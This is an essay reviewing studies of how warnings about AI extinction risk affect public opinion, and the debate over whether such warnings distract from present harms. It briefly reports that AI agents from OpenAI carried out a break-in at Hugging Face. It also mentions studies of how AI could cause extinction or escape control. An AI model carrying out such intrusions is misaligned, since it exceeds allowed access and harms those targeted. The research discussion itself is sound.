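The drop in confidence in safety testing is less certain than its Bayes factor suggests. To avoid repetition, the researchers asked different questions about testing before and after the reading, and gave them to everyone in the same order. If the later questions invited gloomier answers, confidence would have fallen even without the reading. This doesn't affect the comparison of wordings, because both groups answered the same questions, but the Doomsday readers' drop was measured only against their own earlier answers. The Doomsday readers also used more human-like language when they described a chatbot conversation afterwards. Hou and colleagues call the evidence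 for this strong, but they report a Bayes factor of 2.671 and elsewhere call a factor of 2.893 weak, so there may be a misprint.

Describing a person instead of a statistic seems to have a clearer effect. *If trying to communicate about AI risks make it vivid* reports an experiment in which 1,794 people in the United States, Britain and Australia each read one story about harm from AI. Every story raised concern, but stories about an identifiable victim raised it significantly more than statistical ones. Psychologists have found the same pattern in charitable giving and call it the identifiable victim effect. Participants also rated the stories about individuals as more vivid, and this rating statistically explained the difference in concern. That explanation is less certain than the difference itself, because readers may call a story vivid because it upset them.

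The result is a problem for anyone warning about extinction. Extinction would kill eight billion people, but reporters cannot yet describe harm to any one of them.

### Fear, hope and a remedy

A fear appeal is a message that tries to influence people by frightening them. According to a model that the communication researcher Kim Witte published in 1992, people who receive one first judge whether the threat is serious and likely to affect them. If they think it is, they judge whether there is a remedy that works and that they can carry out. People who believe in the remedy act against the danger, while those who don't reduce their fear by avoiding the subject or deciding that the speaker is exaggerating.

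In an experiment at Yale in the 1960s, students were more likely to act on a health warning when they also got practical help in doing so. Howard Leventhal and his colleagues gave students leaflets about tetanus, some much more frightening than others, and recorded who went for a vaccination. About 3 percent of those who received only a leaflet went, compared with 28 percent of those who also got a campus map and advice on planning the visit.

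Protection from a misaligned AI would come from a law or treaty rather than a visit to a clinic. A frightened person therefore has to believe that the measure would work and that their own support would affect whether it is adopted.

A master's student at the University of Oxford applied these ideas to AI in a survey experiment with 1,200 Americans, randomly divided into four groups of about 300. Three groups each read a different article explaining that future AI could cause a catastrophe if somebody misused it or it got out of control. One article covered only the risks, one stressed promising efforts to reduce them, and one moved from fear to hope. The fourth group, the control, read none of them.

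The frightening article raised perceived risk the most, followed by the mixed one and then the hopeful one. Respondents rated the existential risk from AI on a scale from 1 to 7. Among those who read the frightening article, 9 percent chose 7 ("extremely high"), compared with 2 percent of the control group, or roughly 27 people compared with 6. The share of its readers who chose 1 was a third of the share in the control group. Readers trusted the frightening article less than the hopeful one, and it would probably have had a larger effect if they had found it more credible.

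The student also asked about a federal agency that would regulate AI as the Food and Drug Administration regulates medicines. All three articles raised support for it. Support was highest among those who had read the hopeful article, but the differences between the three were small enough to be due to chance. The study shows that a hopeful article can raise support for regulation even though it frightens people less, but it doesn't establish that hope raises support more than fear does.

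Support for regulation was higher among people who thought it would be effective, as Witte's model predicts, and also among those who felt afraid. The frightening article was the most effective at raising support for a six-month pause in AI development, and feeling hopeful reduced that support. A pause is also a remedy, so the model doesn't obviously explain why hope would raise support for regulation but lower it for a pause. Perhaps hopeful readers concluded that the people already working on the problem would solve it without a pause.

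The mixed article didn't come first on perceived risk, support for regulation or support for a pause, although one might expect it to under the model because it presented a threat and then a remedy. The hopeful article also described a threat and a remedy, so the experiment didn't really separate the effects of threat and remedy. A better test would use four articles, describing a mild or a severe threat with or without a remedy.

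The student wrote all three articles, one for each tone, so their effects may be due to particular examples or arguments rather than to fear or hope. The student also admits testing too many things without firm hypotheses. If a researcher makes 20 comparisons where there is no real difference, about one will look significant by the usual standard. The study measured what people said they supported or intended to do. Those who read the fearful or the hopeful article said they were more likely to look for information about AI risks and talk about them, but the effects were small and nobody checked whether they did.

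The hopeful article in that experiment expressed optimism about reducing the risks. Optimism about AI itself can have a different effect. In *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) gave a representative sample of 2,142 Americans positive or negative texts about AI's effect on the environment. They registered their plan in advance, which makes it harder to select favorable results afterwards. People who received the positive message became more optimistic about AI's environmental impact, less supportive of regulation and more supportive of subsidies for adopting AI.

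Electricity use is a very different concern from misalignment, so the result may not carry over. But many warnings about AI also promise benefits. Dario Amodei began his essay on slowing AI by saying that AI could cure most major diseases, and an opening like that might reduce support for the rules he later requests. Researchers could test this by giving half the readers the essay without its opening.

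### Jobs and children first, extinction last

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, compared themes rather than tones. They work for the Seismic Foundation, the campaign agency Blue State and the think tank Centre for Future Generations. On 20 and 21 October 2025 they tested 18 short messages on 1,063 Americans, with three messages on each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, mental health, inequality and existential risk.

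Each respondent answered 15 questions. Each question showed four randomly drawn messages, and respondents picked the most and least compelling, with actions such as signing a petition or contacting a representative in mind. This method, called maximum difference scaling, prevents people from rating everything highly. It also produces a lot of data, since each message appeared about 3,500 times. A message scores around zero if people pick it as most compelling and least compelling equally often.

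Messages about jobs did best on average, and messages about children also did well, with the least variation from one message to another. Weapons of mass destruction came in the middle. Respondents tended to pick messages about inequality, mental health and existential risk as the least compelling, and existential risk scored lowest. According to the results, it was last or second to last in most demographic groups and fourth out of six among people aged 18 to 24, although the abstract says that it came last in every group.

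The method shows which messages people prefer, but not how much effect each one has. Suppose that 40 out of 100 people would sign a petition after seeing the best message and 38 after seeing the worst. A test that asks people only to pick the best and worst messages could still give the two very different scores. The researchers had no comparison group that saw no message, and they didn't ask anyone to sign anything. Respondents were in effect predicting what would influence them, which people are not very good at.

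Three messages are also a small sample of what could be said about a theme. The mental health theme did badly largely because of one line about an AI therapist that made its user "doubt what's even real anymore". Without it, the theme's average would have been around zero. It may also be possible to write stronger existential-risk messages than the ones tested.

The focus groups are another reason to be cautious about the winning theme. Participants cared a lot about jobs but rarely connected their own job with politics, and they often thought it was up to them to retrain. A message about jobs could therefore do best in the comparison without leading anyone to call a member of Congress.

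Trippenbach and colleagues openly aim to mobilise the public. They also believe the existential danger is real, so they had no obvious reason to want it to come last. They plan to use everyday concerns to build pressure for rules such as independent audits and safety testing before release, which could later help against catastrophes too. They admit that such a campaign might achieve only age limits on chatbots. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi have tested a separate question, whether talk of extinction distracts people from everyday harms.

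The message test predates the break-in at Hugging Face and the warnings of September 2026, which gave the public a real incident and a set of familiar names. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) includes focus groups held in July and August 2026, after OpenAI had admitted that its agents carried out the break-in. In a dial test, participants turn a dial to show how they feel about a message as they hear it. Engagious recommends starting with current problems such as jobs, data centres and harm to children, then discussing the break-in, and leaving catastrophe for last. It reports that this order worked with both conservative and liberal men and women.

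This sequence fits the earlier ranking, and the break-in connects today's harms with future ones. But a focus group is a small, guided conversation, so it can't show that the order matters. That would require playing the same messages in the opposite order to a randomly chosen group.

### Three proposed barriers

Trippenbach and colleagues attribute the extinction theme's poor performance to three psychological barriers. One is that people avoid thinking about death. According to terror management theory, people reminded that they will die push the thought away and hold more tightly to what they already believe. If so, a title like *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* would attract attention but be dismissed.

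Another barrier is that people underestimate exponential growth. In the old chessboard story, somebody puts one grain on the first square and doubles the number on each square after that, so the last square holds more than nine quintillion grains. Most people guess far too low. If they make the same mistake about AI systems that improve their successors, a scenario such as "AI 2027" will feel unrealistic to them. The last barrier is that nobody has experienced an AI takeover, and people remember and engage with information better when they can relate it to their own lives.

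The message test supports the ranking much better than it supports these explanations. If people turned away from any mention of death, the messages about weapons of mass destruction should have failed as well, but they did better than those about inequality, which isn't about dying. Limiting the theory to a person's own death wouldn't explain this result, because weapons of mass destruction could kill the respondents too. Children were one of the strongest themes, and it also reminded people of death. When focus groups discussed it, they kept bringing up Sewell Setzer and Adam Raine, two teenagers who killed themselves after long involvement with chatbots.

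Trippenbach and colleagues mention *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about nuclear war that affected public opinion. They say it succeeded because people knew what had happened to Hiroshima and many remembered the Second World War. This would explain why viewers found the film personally relevant, but not why fear of death didn't weaken its effect, since such memories should have increased that fear. Psychologists also disagree about terror management theory. A replication project called Many Labs 4 failed to reproduce one of the theory's classic results, although its supporters have criticised the project's analysis.

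The test did not measure the effect of explaining exponential growth. Measuring that effect would require comparing two versions of an extinction message, only one of which explained how quickly repeated doubling adds up.

Lack of personal reference fits the ranking best, since most people have a job or children, or know somebody who does. Even so, people without children ranked the messages about children second. They may have thought that harm to children is likely and that a government can prevent it. Many of the Americans who disagreed with the 2023 statement on extinction said that other problems mattered more or that AI would not kill everyone. People with either view would rank extinction last even without a psychological barrier. Witte's model suggests the same of people who accept the danger but can't see how signing a petition would help.

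Trippenbach and colleagues acknowledge, when discussing limitations, that they "lack direct experimental evidence" that these mechanisms operate for AI. In their abstract, they present the message test as validating the argument. Within the limits already described, the test validates the advice about which subjects to raise, but it does not show why that advice works.

### Messengers and mechanisms

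Much of the argument over the 2026 warnings was about who was giving them. An experimenter could test whether the source affects readers' responses by showing four groups the same paragraph on misalignment, attributed to a Nobel laureate, an employee who had resigned, a chief executive or nobody. No such experiment appears to have been done. Brodeur and colleagues varied whether the speaker was a scientist or a journalist, but the topic was AI and the environment. *How Scientific Consensus Messaging Promotes Public Support for Socially Good AI* (2026) reports two preregistered experiments on messages about scientific agreement, but these raised support for beneficial uses of AI.

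Scientific agreement would be harder to cite in a warning about extinction, because scientists disagree about the risk. An informal poll suggests that citing them may even backfire. *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument*, by AI Impacts, an organisation that surveys AI researchers, describes the poll. Members of the American public gave their probability that very advanced AI would lead to extinction or a substantial loss of human power, read one of eleven short texts, and then gave their probability again. The text that argued from expert opinion was the least effective at raising that probability.

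A commenter on the poll offered a plausible explanation. The text said that experts put a substantial probability on extinction and gave 5 percent as an example, while the participants' average estimate was 24 percent and their median 11 percent. Someone who starts at 24 percent and learns that experts say 5 has good reason to lower their estimate. Public statements that cite worried scientists don't usually account for an audience that is already more worried than the scientists are.

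The same poll is the closest thing to an experiment on which accounts of how AI would cause disaster persuade people. The arguments that raised probabilities most described ordinary human processes getting out of hand, such as people building catastrophic tools or events moving too fast. Arguments about dangerous new agents ranked lower, including one that treats AI as a second intelligent species, much like Stuart Russell's comparison with gorillas. If this result held up, it would suggest that the public finds the central alignment story less persuasive than related arguments about AI risk.

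The AI Impacts result may well not hold up, because the main round split 500 people across eleven texts, so only about 45 read each one. One text was a control that argued only that AI might contribute a lot to music production. As one would hope, it ranked third from the bottom at raising participants' estimates of the probability of doom, but they rated it the third most compelling. AI Impacts concludes that many of the answers are hard to make sense of.

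In the main round, 20 percent of participants raised their estimate, 15 percent lowered it and 65 percent left it unchanged. The average rise was about 1.3 points. Estimates seem to have depended more on whether people typed a number, moved a slider or pressed a button than on the arguments.

In an earlier, much smaller round, AI Impacts listed counterarguments below each argument, and 21 people lowered their estimate while 7 raised it. This version may be closer to real life than the one that gave the argument alone, because people who hear a warning outside a survey usually soon hear someone dismiss it.

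Field's experiment on AI experts was too small to answer the question. FrameWorks Institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) describes a much larger programme, in which researchers tested metaphors, appeals to values and other frames with 8,255 Americans through interviews, group discussions and survey experiments. The programme dealt with AI's effects on society rather than misalignment. Writers choosing between the genie, paperclip and gorilla analogies therefore still have to rely mostly on their own judgement.

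### An evening at Harvard

All these texts take at most about half an hour to read. In March 2026 Nate Soares, co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, appeared at a Harvard event that lasted about an hour. He spoke for 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics there, then questioned him and raised counterarguments for 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions for another 13. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, by Kestin and Soares, compares the answers of 89 people who took the same survey before and after the event.

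Participants twice estimated the probability of extinction or severe disempowerment, assuming that AI companies carry on largely unimpeded, by choosing one of seven ranges. The median moved up by one range, from 40–60 to 60–80 percent, or from 50 to 70 percent using the midpoints. The mean, which Kestin and Soares calculated from the midpoints, rose less, from 50.5 to 56.9 percent, and 61 percent of the audience gave the same answer both times.

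| How much they had heard before | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

The newcomers changed their estimates most, which makes sense if the argument was new to them, or if people with no settled opinion tend to follow whoever is on stage. Their confidence in their estimates also rose most, though an hour of mostly one speaker's reasoning isn't obviously a good reason to feel surer. The fall among experts comes from just two people. Kestin and Soares asked about familiarity only after the event, so people who had just heard a surprising argument might have understated how much they knew before.

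The audience had chosen to spend an evening on a book with that title, and 93 percent of them already agreed that reducing the risk of extinction should be a global priority. A less interested audience might have been harder to persuade, or easier, because more of them would have been new to the subject. About 180 people came, and 40 of those who answered the first survey are missing from the second. If the least impressed people were the most likely to leave early, the rise would look larger than it was.

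The study had no control group, so the whole change can't be attributed to the arguments. Some people may have reported a higher number because they could tell what the event was for, although the survey was anonymous. A control group could have heard a lecture on another subject and answered the same questions twice. Soares was both the speaker and a co-author of the paper, which is a reason for someone else to repeat the study.

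Earlier studies have the same gap. *The Effectiveness of AI Existential Risk Communication* describes a survey of American and Dutch participants who all received the same material and answered questions before and after. In a pilot study Wilson reports, people read a three-minute explainer on superintelligence. Afterwards, 52 percent were moderately or much more concerned about catastrophic risks, and 56 percent were moderately or much more supportive of federal regulation. These shares can't be compared directly with the third of the Harvard audience who raised their estimates, because people can become more concerned without changing their probability estimates.

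The Harvard audience became more worried despite hearing counterarguments, whereas the counterarguments in AI Impacts' small first round reduced worry. The obvious difference is that Soares could reply to them. A commenter had suggested that AI Impacts follow each counterargument with a written response.

### How long the effects last

In nearly all of these studies, people who read or heard about the dangers of AI were more worried immediately afterwards. The Oxford experiment found this effect using a proper control group, so it isn't just a result of asking the same question twice. But large shifts were uncommon where researchers recorded individual changes. About six in ten people gave the same probability before and after, both in AI Impacts' main round and at Harvard, although one group had read a short text and the other had sat through an hour of discussion. The content of a message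 seems to matter more than whether its author writes that a model "thinks".

None of these studies shows whether the added worry lasts, because the researchers measured it in the same session or on the same evening, before anyone had read a reply to the message. On other political subjects, such effects often fade quickly. During the 2006 campaign for governor of Texas, Alan Gerber and his colleagues randomised when television advertisements were shown in different parts of the state, and found that most of the advertisements' effect had gone within about a week.

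The effects of warnings about AI could fade more slowly, because the subject keeps coming up in the news and each new incident may remind people of what they read. They could also fade faster if the next article people see makes fun of the idea. To find out, researchers would have to survey the same people again a few weeks later, preferably without mentioning the original text. That would be fairly easy with an online panel, but it is no longer possible with the Harvard audience because the survey didn't record who they were.

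## Whether talk of extinction crowds out present harms

Experiments on wording and tone measure whether a warning makes people more worried about catastrophe, but many critics object that such warnings distract people from present harms. A warning about extinction might persuade nobody and still take up ten minutes of airtime that would otherwise have gone to a story about biased hiring software.

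According to the distraction hypothesis, talk of human extinction from AI draws attention away from harms AI already causes, such as discrimination, fake images and lost jobs. Reporters, funders and legislators have limited time and money. Proponents argue that extinction attracts a lot of both because it is a vivid subject, even though the case for it is speculative, and that this leaves less for work on present harms. The hypothesis needs evidence that the time and money would otherwise have gone to that work. An article about extinction may replace one about football, and a donor who pays for research on superintelligence might otherwise have bought malaria nets.

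### From the pause letter to *Nature*

In 2021 Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Margaret Mitchell and a co-author published "Stochastic Parrots", a paper on the risks and limits of large language models. The pause letter of March 2023 cited it. Three days later the four replied in DAIR (2023), a statement from the research institute Gebru founded. They wrote that it is "dangerous to distract ourselves with a fantasized AI-enabled utopia or apocalypse". They said the letter ignored companies that exploit workers and take data on a massive scale, the spread of synthetic media, and the concentration of power in a few hands.

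They also objected that phrases such as "powerful digital minds" shift blame from companies to machines. They wanted rules requiring developers to disclose their training data and answer for what their systems produce.

Their claim that the letter addressed none of the ongoing harms is overstated. The letter raised propaganda and job losses, and they agreed with its proposal for watermarks. Their argument that the dramatic passages overshadowed such proposals is stronger. Mitchell told Reuters in *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* that "ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have".

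The one-sentence statement on extinction released in May 2023 drew a similar reply. *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023) argued that a global priority should be urgent as well as important, and gave the pandemic, the war in Ukraine and climate change as examples. It added that the industry leaders who signed the statement should shut down their data centres at once if they really thought that present systems or their immediate successors might kill everyone.

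A June 2023 editorial in *Nature* made this argument, telling readers to stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday. *Big bang, low bar* (Price, 2024), a reply by the philosopher Huw Price, quotes it at length. The editors called "fearmongering narratives about existential risks" unconstructive and compared them to a magician's sleight of hand. They added that the image of an all-powerful machine helps technology firms by encouraging investment and weakening arguments for regulation. The distraction hypothesis doesn't depend on this last point, which resembles the marketing objection.

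### The argument returns in 2026

Six days after Jacob Coxon announced his resignation from Anthropic, the headline of Ball's article called apocalyptic fantasies an "annoying distraction" from AI's real problems. The Los Angeles Times' *No, AI bots won’t extinguish humanity on their own* (30 September 2026) named two of the neglected problems, job losses and environmental damage from data centres. The researcher Sara Hooker, interviewed for NDTV's *Extinction Not A Credible Risk*, asked why people were "so centered on this one future event". She was more concerned about misinformation and who gets access to AI.

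Gebru applied the argument to legal liability on 1 October. According to Democracy Now!'s *The Real Existential Risk Is AI CEOs Avoiding Oversight* (2026), she said that technology leaders advertise their systems as superintelligent instead of discussing how unreliable they are, and lobby to police themselves so that nobody holds them liable under existing laws. A customer harmed by a faulty product can already go to court, whereas superintelligence seems to require new laws. MDZ's *Por qué el discurso apocalíptico de la IA es una cortina* reports that she also thinks politicians rush to legislate based on company press releases, which produces badly drafted laws. In a later interview, described in Fakti.bg's *AI Should Not Be Reduced to a National Security Issue*, she said that talk of rivalry between countries also draws attention away from discrimination and opaque decisions. If so, some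 of the distraction would remain even if everyone stopped mentioning extinction.

In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, Marcus (2026) makes a more serious accusation than distraction. He thinks a decade of doom talk has made the leading AI companies richer and more powerful, because venture capitalists "toss in billions more" every time they hear it. But he gives no evidence that the warnings caused the investment, and investors had other reasons to put money into AI. Big Technology's *It’s Time to Bring Some Sanity to the AI Risk Conversation* predicted the opposite effect in September, that calls for pauses would hurt the companies' revenue and their plans to sell shares.

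### Three experiments with headlines

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) is the most direct test of the hypothesis on readers. Hoes and Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, trace the worry back to 2016, well before ChatGPT. They ran three online survey experiments with 10,800 people in total and registered their hypotheses in advance. The first experiment, in February 2024, had 3,000 American participants. The second, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans.

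Each experiment randomly divided participants into four groups. One group saw five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Another saw five about present harms, a third saw five about benefits, and the control group saw none. Hoes and Gilardi started from real headlines and had ChatGPT rewrite them in the style of *The New York Times*, so that writing style would not differ between the groups.

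Participants then rated existential risks, immediate risks and benefits. In the first experiment they rated how likely AI was to cause an outcome "or be capable of causing" it. Hoes and Gilardi realised that this might mix up two questions, so the second experiment asked separately how likely each outcome was within ten years and how significant it would be if it happened. The third used all three measures. The table shows how far the existential headlines moved the average rating, compared with the control group. The adjusted P values account for the large number of comparisons, and researchers usually require a value below 0.05 to call an effect statistically significant.

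| What participants rated | Experiment | Scale | Change | Adjusted P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential risks | First | 1–5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
| | Third | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | Third | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate risks | First | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| | Third | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | Third | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate risks | Second | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
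| | Third | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate risks | Second | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | Third | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The existential headlines made AI seem more capable of causing a catastrophe. The average rating rose by 0.28, as it would if 28 in every 100 people moved up by one point and the rest didn't move. If these headlines had distracted people from present harms, the ratings in the lower rows should have fallen. Most rose slightly, and only one rise, in the first experiment, was clearly more than chance.

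Only the drop of 0.42 points in the second experiment fits the distraction hypothesis, and it just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. The third experiment was a better test because it was larger and each participant rated every statement instead of one drawn at random. Its result implies a margin of error from a drop of about 0.2 points to a rise of about 0.4, so a small distraction effect is still possible, but a drop as large as 0.42 looks unlikely.

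In every group, including the one that had just read about catastrophe, participants thought AI more capable of causing present harms than existential ones, and present harms more likely. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Gilardi says that people are "much more worried" about present risks. The study's three measures don't quite show that, because none of them measured worry. As with the surveys of AI researchers, the harm that people think more likely isn't necessarily the one that worries them most. Participants thought the two kinds of harm would be about equally significant.

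Hoes and Gilardi's results are strong evidence against the idea that reading about extinction for a few minutes makes people dismiss bias or job losses. But participants could rate both kinds of risk highly, whereas people with limited time and money have to choose between them. Hoes and Gilardi also asked some participants to rank outcomes and gave some the chance to sign a petition, but they judge the distraction hypothesis by the ratings.

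Comparing the existential headlines with no headlines also does not test part of the critics' argument. The critics fear that a newspaper will print an article about extinction in place of one about a hiring program, which readers then never see. To measure that loss, researchers would compare people who read about extinction with people who read about present harms. They could use the same groups to test whether attention to present harms distracts from extinction, as people who fear extinction sometimes complain.

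Hoes states the conclusion more cautiously than the paper's title does. According to the university, she said that discussing long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones.

### Newsrooms, budgets and parliaments

The content analyses limit how much news coverage of extinction could have displaced coverage of present harms. In the English-language coverage from 2022 to 2024 that Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos studied, 7.2 percent of the articles that mentioned any harm from AI mentioned existential risk. Even if each of those articles had replaced one about present harms, there would otherwise have been only about 8 percent more coverage of present harms. But the study counts every article equally, and its data end nearly two years before the September warnings. To study the effect of those warnings, researchers could compare the number of articles about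 biased software or fake images in the weeks before and after Coxon's resignation.

University of Washington's *Sky-is-falling scenarios distract from risks AI poses today* describes a paper in which ethicists blame reporters, as well as the people who predict disaster, for drawing attention away from present risks. However, the September warnings also brought specialists in present harms onto the air. In Between The Lines' *AI Potential Danger Provokes Calls for Development Slow Down, Regulation*, the interviewer opened with Coxon's resignation before questioning Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology. She said her organisation hadn't focused on self-improving AI because it works on the technology already in people's lives. The warnings also led to Hooker discussing misinformation on NDTV, though she first had to spend time on extinction. A few interviews aren't enough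 to show whether the warnings brought more attention to present harms than they took away.

There is even less evidence about money. Marcus thinks people who warn of doom have raised perhaps close to a billion dollars, but he cites no source. Even an exact figure wouldn't show whether work on present harms lost funding, because that depends on what the donors would have funded instead. A donor who would give only to prevent extinction takes nothing from research on discrimination. Crowding out is more plausible where a government divides a fixed research budget, but no study appears to have tracked such a budget to see which projects lost funding.

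At least one case from law-making counts against the hypothesis. President Biden's executive order on AI, issued in October 2023, five months after the extinction statement, required developers of the most powerful models to report safety tests and told agencies to deal with discrimination by algorithms. Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist who had made the distraction argument himself, later said he had been wrong. He cited the order as an example of how the campaigns for AI safety and AI ethics had helped each other, though they were generally unwilling to work together. He had changed his mind before Hoes and Gilardi published their results.

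One order is a small sample, and politicians' attention was much greater in 2026. *What to make of warnings that AI may pose an existential threat* (Brumfiel, 2026) reports that Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon both spoke about AI going rogue at a gathering in Washington that September. They may not have spent any less time on other AI problems as a result. The *Los Angeles Times* column says the warnings distract from the damage done by data centres, but they could even lead to action on it. Big Technology predicts that the warnings may well lead to pauses in data centre construction.

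Whether the two concerns compete also depends on the remedy. The AI researchers Brauner and Chan argue in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks* that dealing with AI's present problems could help prevent extinction. Bogen likewise sees haste as a cause of both dangers, since companies under pressure to move quickly have little time to ask whether a system is safe or wanted. A rule that gives them more time would help with both. But inspectors have limited time, and the hours they spend testing whether a model can escape its developer's control are not available for checking whether it marks down women's job applications.

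### "Big bang, low bar"

Price's reply to *Nature* disputes another part of the argument, that people can ignore extinction because it is speculative. He argues that the more disastrous a possible failure would be, the less likely it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. He proposes that the slogan "big bang, low bar" become as familiar as "correlation is not causation".

His main example is the space shuttle *Challenger*. Engineers at the company that supplied its rubber seals warned that cold weather could make them fail. NASA officials objected to a delay, the company's managers overruled their own engineers, and the shuttle exploded in January 1986, killing its crew of seven. NASA's management had aimed for a risk of 1 in 100,000, but the engineers whom the physicist Richard Feynman questioned afterwards put it at about 1 in 100.

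AI could put eight billion lives at stake. Price suggests the risk of commercial aviation, about one serious accident in 10 million flights, as a crude upper limit on the acceptable risk from AI. A 1 in 10 million chance of losing eight billion people is an expected loss of 800 lives, which would justify some effort at prevention. But the aviation figure is a risk per flight, and Price doesn't say what the equivalent of a flight is for AI. A limit of 1 in 10 million for each model trained would be far looser than the same limit for a century of AI development.

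The principle also affects who has to prove what. Emergency doctors treat many people who turn out not to be having a heart attack, because sending home someone who is having one could be fatal. Courts do the reverse and let some guilty people go to avoid convicting the innocent. Price argues that AI risk should be treated like a possible heart attack. In his view, anyone who wants extinction taken seriously has to show only that it isn't wildly improbable, while anyone who wants to set it aside has to be nearly certain that it won't happen. He doubts that *Nature*'s editors had the expertise to be that certain.

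Price isn't neutral, since he used to be academic director of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, as an earlier version of the paper, Price (2023), mentions. But his argument can be judged without trusting him, and it shows that a risk being "speculative" is no reason for silence. The engineers who warned about the seals also relied partly on judgement, because they had no large trials to go on.

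A low bar for putting risks on the agenda doesn't establish how much attention extinction should get. Price accepts that time and money are finite, but says that regulators have to deal with both short-term and long-term risks and that decisions made now may limit later choices. A critic could agree with this and still think that extinction got far too much attention in September 2026.

### The mugger's objection

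If a tiny probability is enough to put a high-stakes risk on the agenda, anyone could add an invented catastrophe by making it big enough. Philosophers call this problem Pascal's mugging. In one version, an unarmed stranger demands a man's wallet and threatens to kill a trillion people by magic if he refuses. The man doesn't believe it, but if he gives the threat even a one in a billion chance of being true, refusing means an expected thousand deaths and so seems reckless.

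Price answers that the probabilities people give for an AI disaster are far from tiny, and that decision-makers should rely on the expertise of those who raise the concern. Critics reject those probabilities. Talking Points Memo's *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Pointers From Gary Marcus* questions where they come from and says that most insiders know very little about the fields in which they imagine the extinction event starting. Michael Vermeer of the research organisation RAND, quoted in the Los Angeles Times, calls such forecasts "prophecies" because they all rest on untestable assumptions.

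If the critics are right, Price can't use the stated probabilities to show that the risk is large. To justify ignoring the risk, though, the critics would have to show that it is tiny, and the lack of a reliable number doesn't show that. Big Technology calls the risk "completely unquantifiable" but still says it would be unwise to discount the fears completely.

Requiring expert support would rule out the mugger's claim, since no body of specialists believes he has magic. Expert support is a less certain guide to AI if insiders know as little about routes to extinction as their critics say. It may be better to ask whether anyone can investigate the threat. Vermeer and his colleagues at RAND studied whether AI could cause extinction through nuclear weapons, pathogens or deliberate changes to the climate. They couldn't rule extinction out, but found that anyone attempting it would have to overcome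 significant constraints. A study like that costs little, and its results can justify more attention or less. Nobody could study the mugger's magic in this way. Little evidence can therefore be enough to justify a first study, while a worldwide ban can require much more.

Anyone who sets a low bar for taking seriously the risk that AI will cause extinction has to set the same bar for the risk of an extinction that AI could have prevented. For example, slowing AI down might delay a medicine that would stop the next great plague. Choosing between the two risks requires comparing their probabilities, and there is no reliable estimate of either.
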